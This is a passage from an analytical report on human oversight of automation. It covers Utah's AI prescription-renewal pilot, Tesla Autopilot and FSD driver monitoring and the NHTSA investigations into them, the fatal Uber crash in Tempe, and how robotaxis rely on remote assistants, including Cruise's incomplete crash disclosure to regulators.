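Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even if that doctor never sees it. The state holds that the doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. When the pilot began, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law said it reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device" (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). By phase three, that principle would depend on a very loose definition of a doctor's approval.

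The named doctor could easily become a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The contract offers some protection, because the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals where they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but it was unclear at first whom they could hold responsible. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for these renewals. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability and must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI.

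Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised the liability problem in March. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she thought the safeguards were meaningful and the programme might improve access, but that there was little evidence about the AI's performance before launch. Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. But two of the researchers were Doctronic founders, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription.

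Mello also worried that patients would lose a reason to see a doctor. Physicians use an expiring prescription to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the original prescriber receives no alert when the AI renews a drug, so that doctor may not notice that the patient has stopped coming. The contract does limit how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, which preserves some of this contact.

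### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the pilot was still in phase one in July, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The contract's first term ended in October. As of early December, the AI office does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two, and the independent reviewers do not appear to have reported. Without an extension, a licensed prescriber would have to authorise every renewal, as one did throughout phase one.

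August AI has joined Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions in Utah, and the state has also begun to allow new treatments. Nolla Health may use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. The rules for such pilots are tougher in some ways. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors before it can advance. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. Mello had warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, though she also noted that most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot are low risk.

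Arizona, Texas and Delaware also have sandboxes, and Wyoming has been preparing one. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but no state besides Utah appears to have let AI renew prescriptions yet. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal sandbox for AI companies, but the proposal has apparently not become law. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, is funding AI agents to help manage heart disease.

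## Tesla Autopilot and the driver who must keep watching

In Utah, a doctor's check on a prescription renewal may cost Doctronic more than the $4 it charges the patient. Tesla can keep its human check indefinitely at almost no cost, because its customers supervise the driving software unpaid. But it has a commercial reason to make the check lenient, since much of the appeal of a car that steers itself is that the driver can relax, and drivers dislike constant reminders to pay attention.

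Tesla's two main systems are Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that slows for traffic ahead. FSD can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to supervise it at all times.

### Why the legal category depends on the driver

Both products are Level 2 driver assistance on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, uses the same scale and wrote in an information request to carmakers that the driver of a Level 2 car "must remain fully and continuously engaged" in driving. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away until it signals them to take over.

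A car's automation level describes how the maker divides the work between car and driver, and is weak evidence of how well the car drives. Two cars with identical software could belong to different levels if one company told drivers to watch the road and the other told them they could read. As with the intended use of a medical device, the category depends largely on how the company describes the human's role. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out that FSD remains Level 2, with the driver responsible throughout, however much of the driving the software does.

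Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the driver as "the operator of the vehicle", who must keep their attention on the road and their hands on the wheel at all times. If the car crashes, Tesla can point to that duty. That would be harder with a Level 3 system, which permits the driver to look away.

### How the car checks attention

Autopilot at first monitored drivers mainly by measuring the turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel. Newer Teslas also have a cabin camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the car detects inattention, it shows a message, then adds sounds and more prominent warnings, and finally forces the driver to take over. Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings temporarily lose access to the system.

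Each of these measures tracks attention only indirectly. Torque indicates that something is moving the wheel, and a camera can detect where someone is looking, but a driver can look straight at a stopped truck while thinking about something else. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, that you can have your eyes on the road and be "a million miles away in your head". Driver monitoring is still useful for catching people who are looking at a phone or have fallen asleep, but it can't restore the vigilance that people lose when they watch a machine that rarely requires them to intervene.

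The weakness of the steering-wheel torque check became a public issue after a Tesla drove under a tractor-trailer in Williston, Florida, in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation without a recall but criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot, according to AgriNews (2023). Some drivers found the check easy to fool, and Teslas began hitting emergency vehicles stopped on highways.

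### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation, starting with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It widened the inquiry in June 2022 under the number EA22002 and closed it in April 2024. By then it had examined 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use.

They set aside 489 of these, in many cases because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

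| Type of crash | Crashes | Typical course of events |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car slid off a wet or slippery road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's hands cancelled Autosteer, apparently without the driver realising, and the car left the road |

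The frontal collisions were the deadliest, with 14 people killed in 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators judged whether a driver could have reacted by measuring how long the hazard was visible before impact. They had enough video and vehicle data to do this for 109 frontal collisions. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with at least ten seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds. In 82% of 135 incidents, drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

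In one of these crashes, in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and the Model Y's driver died. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The late braking is weak evidence of how attentive Autopilot users were in general, because drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time mostly did not crash and so are missing from the data. It is more telling that the drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. The checks could therefore pass people who were not ready to take over, which is good evidence that they were too weak, whatever share of Autopilot users were inattentive.

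### A weak check on a permissive system

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". It objected that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it while doing little to confirm that they were still watching. Autopilot encouraged trust by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on, even on roads Tesla had not designed it for. A lenient check might be tolerable on a system that needs constant help from the driver, because the driver has to pay attention to use it at all.

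Autopilot also discouraged drivers from sharing the steering. In the rival cars that NHTSA tested, the driver could nudge the wheel, for example to give a cyclist more room, and lane-centring would pause and then resume. Autopilot resisted the nudge, and if the driver pushed harder, Autosteer switched off while the cruise control kept the car at speed. If the driver didn't notice, nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 accidental overrides that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

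The name was also a problem because, as NHTSA observed, "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas rivals tended to use words such as "assist" or "team".

Tesla never told drivers that they could stop watching the road, but the requirement weakened in practice because Tesla sold a product that made them likely to stop and did little to detect it when they did. Commercial pressure is a plausible cause, since a car that requires less attention is more pleasant to own. The published findings describe the design but do not include internal documents on why Tesla chose it.

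### What the crash counts can't show

To determine whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, researchers would need more than the counts of 467 crashes and 13 fatal ones. They would also need the number of miles people drove with Autopilot and the crash rate of similar drivers in similar cars on similar roads.

Comparisons of crash rates can be very misleading if they ignore the type of road. Suppose that people driving unaided crash once per million miles in towns and once per 4 million miles on highways, and drive equally far on each. On average they crash once per 1.6 million miles. A system that people use only on highways, and that crashes once per 3 million miles, would look nearly twice as safe as the average driver, but its crash rate would be a third higher than that of unaided drivers on the same highways.

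Differences in reporting make comparisons between carmakers unreliable too. Many Teslas automatically report serious crashes to the company over a mobile connection, while most of the rivals that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report them. A higher count for Tesla could therefore partly reflect better reporting. But Tesla also misses many crashes. It largely receives data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes, according to NHTSA. The data may also fail to reach Tesla because the crash breaks the antenna or the car has no signal.

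NHTSA based its finding on the circumstances of individual crashes rather than on a crash rate, arguing that attentive drivers could have avoided many of them. That is a sound basis for calling the attention check defective, even if Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused, because a better check could keep the benefit and reduce the harm.

### The recall and its five changes

NHTSA officials met Tesla several times between October and December 2023 and pressed for a recall. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The company wrote that it was acting to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It accepted only that its controls might not be enough to prevent "driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

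NHTSA used almost the same phrase but added the word "foreseeable". If misuse is only the driver's fault, a clearer warning is more than the maker has to provide, but if the maker could foresee that many drivers would stop watching, the design ought to account for it, as a childproof cap on a medicine bottle accounts for children who ignore instructions.

Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

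1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, an accidental override cancels the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realise what has happened.
2. The car became stricter about attention when it approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
3. It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
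4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings became larger and moved higher on the central screen, nearer the driver's line of sight.

The suspension was probably the most promising of these, because it gives drivers a reason to pay attention even when they don't fear a crash. But it works only if the car detects inattention, and drivers who pass a weak check while daydreaming get no warnings and so are never suspended.

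None of the changes confined Autopilot to the highways Tesla had designed it for. The company could have reduced the mismatch by checking drivers more strictly or by letting the system do less. It added checks but did not restrict what the system could do.

### Doubts about the fix

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) mentions 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three earlier crash patterns had continued. None of the 20 crashes had a reported injury.

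The 20 crashes counted after the recall don't settle whether it failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month, which looks like a large improvement. But the new count was preliminary, and many cars did not get the software until weeks or months after December. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash involving FSD until June 2024. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which is needed to settle the question.

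The other doubts concern the remedy itself and do not depend on crash counts. Owners of existing cars had to find the single-pull setting in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. People who do not know that they might cancel Autosteer by accident are unlikely to look for a setting that protects them from it. NHTSA's test centre compared cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the stricter monitoring that follows activation. It had sent out updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes without making them part of the recall.

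Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had made the smallest fix it thought NHTSA might accept. The published record does not confirm that motive. But a default setting costs no more to program than an optional one, so engineering cost does not explain the choice. More likely, Tesla did not want to change how Autopilot felt to two million existing owners. NHTSA asked for every document on that decision and for the qualifications of the staff who evaluated driver behavior. Tesla was laying off about a tenth of its workforce at the time, and Cummings suspected that such experts would be among those laid off.

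By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had received the software update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very high completion rate for a vehicle recall, but it measures only how many cars received the update. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update works, more than two and a half years after it began to investigate.

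### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

Full Self-Driving (FSD) has widened the gap between what Tesla tells drivers to do and what the car checks. In 2024 Tesla began to rely mainly on the cabin camera to monitor drivers when FSD was on, so those who kept their eyes on the road no longer had to keep moving the wheel to show they were paying attention. The owner's manual still told them to keep their hands on it.

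A driver's gaze is probably a better sign of attention than pressure on the wheel, and drivers who get warnings when they are already watching learn to ignore them. But keeping hands on the wheel also shortens the time it takes to steer away from danger. If Tesla thinks this is no longer necessary, it could say so in the manual and defend the decision with evidence. Keeping the strict wording but enforcing a looser standard lets the company market a relaxed drive while the driver remains in breach of the instructions.

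Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further in December 2025, writing that the latest version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, whatever software the car runs. In a letter connected to its FSD investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it still stood by its instruction on drivers' hands and attention, and how it reconciled that instruction with "conflicting public statements".

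The letter also covered a feature that suggests FSD to drivers who seem drowsy. The Level 2 classification assumes that an alert driver is there to correct the software. Tesla could reasonably argue that some tired people will keep driving whatever the car tells them, and that they are safer with software steering than alone, but this argument treats the software as a substitute for an alert driver. The prompt might also persuade some drivers to continue when they would otherwise have stopped to rest. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and NHTSA was right to ask for evidence rather than wait to see what happened on the road.

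### When FSD can't see

In March 2026 NHTSA moved its inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), which covers about 3.2 million Teslas, to the engineering analysis stage, which typically comes before a possible recall. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras, which can lose visibility in sun glare, dust or fog. The software is supposed to detect when visibility has deteriorated and warn the driver.

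In the crashes described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either failed to detect the reduced visibility or warned the driver too late for them to react. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. It also described limits in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

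The warning matters most to a driver whose attention has drifted, though a fully attentive driver might have seen the glare and slowed down without it. Bainbridge's point about sudden handovers applies here, because a driver who has watched FSD handle the road for an hour has to recognise in a second or two that it no longer can.

A separate investigation began in October 2025 and covers 2.9 million cars. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the investigation followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. NHTSA does not treat every fault as a reason for a recall. The same article reports that the agency closed an inquiry into a feature for moving a parked Tesla by phone because the roughly 100 crashes it knew of had happened at low speed and injured nobody.

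### Sleeping drivers

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation. NBC had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep or distracted in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, and 13 citations that police had issued to drivers in California. One owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away" (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

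The videos show that the monitoring sometimes fails, but not how often, because people who film themselves for attention are not typical owners and most people who doze off do not post a video. The owner's remark is more useful because it explains why it is so difficult to supervise software that keeps improving. Each uneventful trip gives a driver more reason to trust the car, but a few hundred good trips reveal very little about an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles.

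Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that Krishnamoorthi asked five questions in his letter and set a deadline of 30 September. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards when the cabin camera could not see the driver properly. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter but has said that both its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

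### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla argues that its software makes driving much safer. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Musk presented a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Several lawmakers disputed these figures in a letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office. They wrote that Tesla's methods "systematically inflate FSD's apparent safety advantage" and warned that such statistics can encourage drivers to rely on the software too much.

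Even an accurate crash figure would measure the software and the driver together. Suppose cars using FSD crash once per 5 million miles, and their drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes the software would otherwise cause. Without drivers, the cars would crash once per 500,000 miles. A good record for supervised driving is therefore a reason to value the supervision, and cannot by itself justify looser checks on drivers or a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

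Whether FSD is safer than an unaided driver is a separate question from whether it has a defect. It may well be safer on average, since it does not tire and has cameras on every side, but Tesla would still have a duty to fix a warning that comes too late.

### Who is to blame after a crash

A fatal crash in Texas in June 2026 illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to assign responsibility. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, looked into the crash. In July its investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The finding favours Tesla, since the software was not in full control. It doesn't explain why the driver intervened, and the 111 accidental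 overrides of Autopilot show that people sometimes take over without meaning to.

By contrast, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the company redacted details from its report, so the public can't tell what the car or the driver did in the final seconds.

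Tesla won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it 33% responsible for a 2019 Florida crash that killed a young woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. It assigned the other 67% of the responsibility to the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone. The verdict weakens the legal protection Tesla gets from requiring drivers to supervise Autopilot. If other juries reach similar conclusions, Tesla will pay more for crashes that lenient driver monitoring fails to prevent, and will have a stronger financial reason to improve that monitoring.

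In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla kept the licence after it changed its marketing in California, which included dropping the name "Autopilot". California used its power to license dealers to obtain a change that NHTSA had not secured in the eight years after it first criticised the marketing.

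### How other carmakers compare

By contrast, General Motors and Ford openly dropped the hands-on rule for their hands-free systems, Super Cruise and BlueCruise. A camera watches the driver's face, and the hands-free mode works only on highways that the company has mapped in advance.

These systems are also unproven. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It considered how well each system monitored the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated and whether it encouraged the driver to stay involved. Eleven systems were rated "poor", the lowest rating, including Ford's BlueCruise and the then-current versions of Autopilot and FSD. Super Cruise was rated "marginal", and only a Lexus system was rated "acceptable". Weak safeguards were therefore common in the industry,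 although NHTSA thought Tesla combined them with an unusually permissive system.

The ratings measure design features, not whether cars with better safeguards crash less. In April 2026, Claims Journal reported the NTSB's view that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety. If that is right, better monitoring may make a convenient feature less dangerous without making it safer than ordinary driving.

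### Europe's rule on driver assistance

European regulators examine such systems before sale. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171, an international rule on driver control assistance systems. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval process involved 18 months of testing, 1.6 million kilometres of driving on European roads and more than 400 requirements.

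As in the United States, the driver keeps full legal responsibility. But according to Electrek (2026), the regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for preventing overreliance, using visual, audible and physical warnings. If the driver stops paying attention, the system can temporarily disable itself. Tesla must also report safety-critical incidents and send RDW a performance report at least once a year. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before switching on FSD.

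RDW says that the European software "differs substantially" from the American version, so its approval is weak evidence about FSD in the United States. The approval shows that Tesla can build a stricter product when a regulator requires it for sale. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW credits "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" for its conclusion that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. The human check is thus central to the approval, whereas American law lets the manufacturer decide how good that check should be. However, RDW did not compare FSD with careful driving without an assistance system.

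Outsiders can't examine the evidence behind that conclusion because the safety assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. Popa reports that by September 2026 Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. Mutual recognition spares companies from repeating tests in every country, but it also lets one authority's mistake spread to the rest. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was more cautious and announced in June that it was assessing the system's safety itself, particularly in Finnish conditions.

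## Driverless cars: from test driver to remote operator

Tesla's customers supervise their cars unpaid, but a company developing a driverless taxi has to pay someone to sit in each test car and take over if the software makes a mistake. The company saves the cost of a taxi driver only when it removes that person, and some states now issue permits for cars without a driver. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 showed how little protection a test driver may offer.

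### The last six seconds in Tempe

A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph at night when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. There was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
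|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing its record of her movement at each change |
| 1.2 | The software identified a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |
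| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph |

Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterward, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

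These choices left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of trusting automation too much.

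### Why Uber went from two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

Uber told the NTSB that it made the change because the tablet had made recording simpler and because using one operator per car let it run more test cars. The second reason is direct evidence of pressure to get more testing from the same staff.

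Other accounts suggest that Uber was also in a hurry. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays New York Times reporting that Uber removed the second backup driver despite some employees' safety concerns and planned to launch a driverless service in Arizona by December. An engineer quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* compared the tablet work to drivers "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". The launch date may well have influenced the staffing decision, but neither account cites a document that connects them.

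Uber may have been doing more test driving than necessary. Smart Cities Dive reported that, before the crash, a manager named Miller recommended having more than one operator per car and wrote that Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still get what it needed.

Uber also did little to check that operators were watching the road. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

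Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. Uber could therefore cut its operators from two per car to one without asking a regulator or producing evidence that one was enough.

### Who faced charges

In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

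The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. That description was more accurate before Uber combined the driver's role with the second operator's role. Vasquez's lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber left her alone in the car.

The case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had some control, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But only she faced criminal charges, although the NTSB also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

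### How permits replace the person in the car

California first permitted driverless testing on 2 April 2018, two weeks after Herzberg's death. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the rules adopted in April 2026 the most significant update since then. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

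Meeting the mileage requirement is very weak evidence of safety by itself. A car that caused one serious injury per million miles would have a 95% chance of causing none in 50,000 miles. The protection the permit process offers depends much more on the quality of the safety case and on what the state does after granting the permit.

A taxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. In August, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The plan covers a larger service area and a new vehicle.

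### Remote driving and remote advice

Driverless taxis still rely on people, who now work in offices. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a network. A remote assistant gives advice, for example by answering a question about a blocked lane or suggesting a way round it, while the software keeps control.

Remote driving depends heavily on the connection. At 30 mph, a car travels 22 feet during a half-second delay. Remote advice, which is mainly what Waymo uses, is less sensitive to delay because the car can usually wait for an answer, but an assistant who isn't watching continuously can't catch a sudden mistake.

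California's new rules set licensing and training standards for both jobs. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The DMV's announcement mentions no limit on how many cars one worker may handle and no rule about where workers must be. There appear to be no federal rules on any of these points; federal vehicle standards mainly govern how companies build cars.

A limit on cars per worker would be hard to set because demand for help is uneven. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 cars needs 30 seconds of advice once an hour. On average, about eight workers will be busy. If a power cut raises this to once every five minutes, the company needs 100 workers. Keeping that many on duty all year would be expensive, so the company has a reason to accept long waits when demand surges.

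In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do, and the company acknowledged that delayed answers had contributed to congestion. California's 30-second rule would not have applied, because it covers calls from first responders, not requests from the cars.

In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines, which drew criticism in Congress. Their location raises reasonable questions about network security and knowledge of American roads, but it may matter less than how well they do the job.

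### School buses and construction zones

An incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 showed that remote assistants can make a car less safe. A Waymo stopped behind a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the worker was in Michigan, so a rule keeping these jobs in the United States would not have prevented the mistake.

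Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses during the 2025 school year. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company declined. Waymo said it had finished updating its software by 17 November 2025 and issued a recall that December. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the update. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened an investigation of 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had worked.

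Remote advice has a different weakness on freeways because it depends on the software recognising that it needs help. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Software that doesn't recognise the zone has no trigger to request advice about it. Goodman and Morgan raised the same problem about medical AI that has to refer hard cases to a doctor.

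Waymo restricted its freeway driving and then recalled its cars, but the problem returned in November, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

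Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that after the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, the company paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order covers only California. Waymo still runs driverless taxis on other roads in 15 metropolitan areas. As of early December, the DMV does not appear to have lifted the restriction.

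### What Cruise left out

Regulators can act on incidents like these only if they learn about them. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. It moved off before a remote assistant could have stopped it.

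The DMV said that when Cruise met its officials the next day, the company did not disclose that the car had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" without pointing out the dragging, and that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

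The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Without a test driver to tell them what the car did, investigators rely largely on the company's recordings. The 2026 California rules require companies to report more, including system failures and immobilised vehicles. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours (Covington, 2026). These notices give the state a source of information that companies don't control.

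### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla has varied whether an employee rides in its robotaxis and where that employee sits. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could tell the car to stop, but could not easily steer or use the brake pedal. In September Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that used highways. In January 2026 it began offering some Austin rides with no employee in the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless rides, an employee sat behind the wheel.

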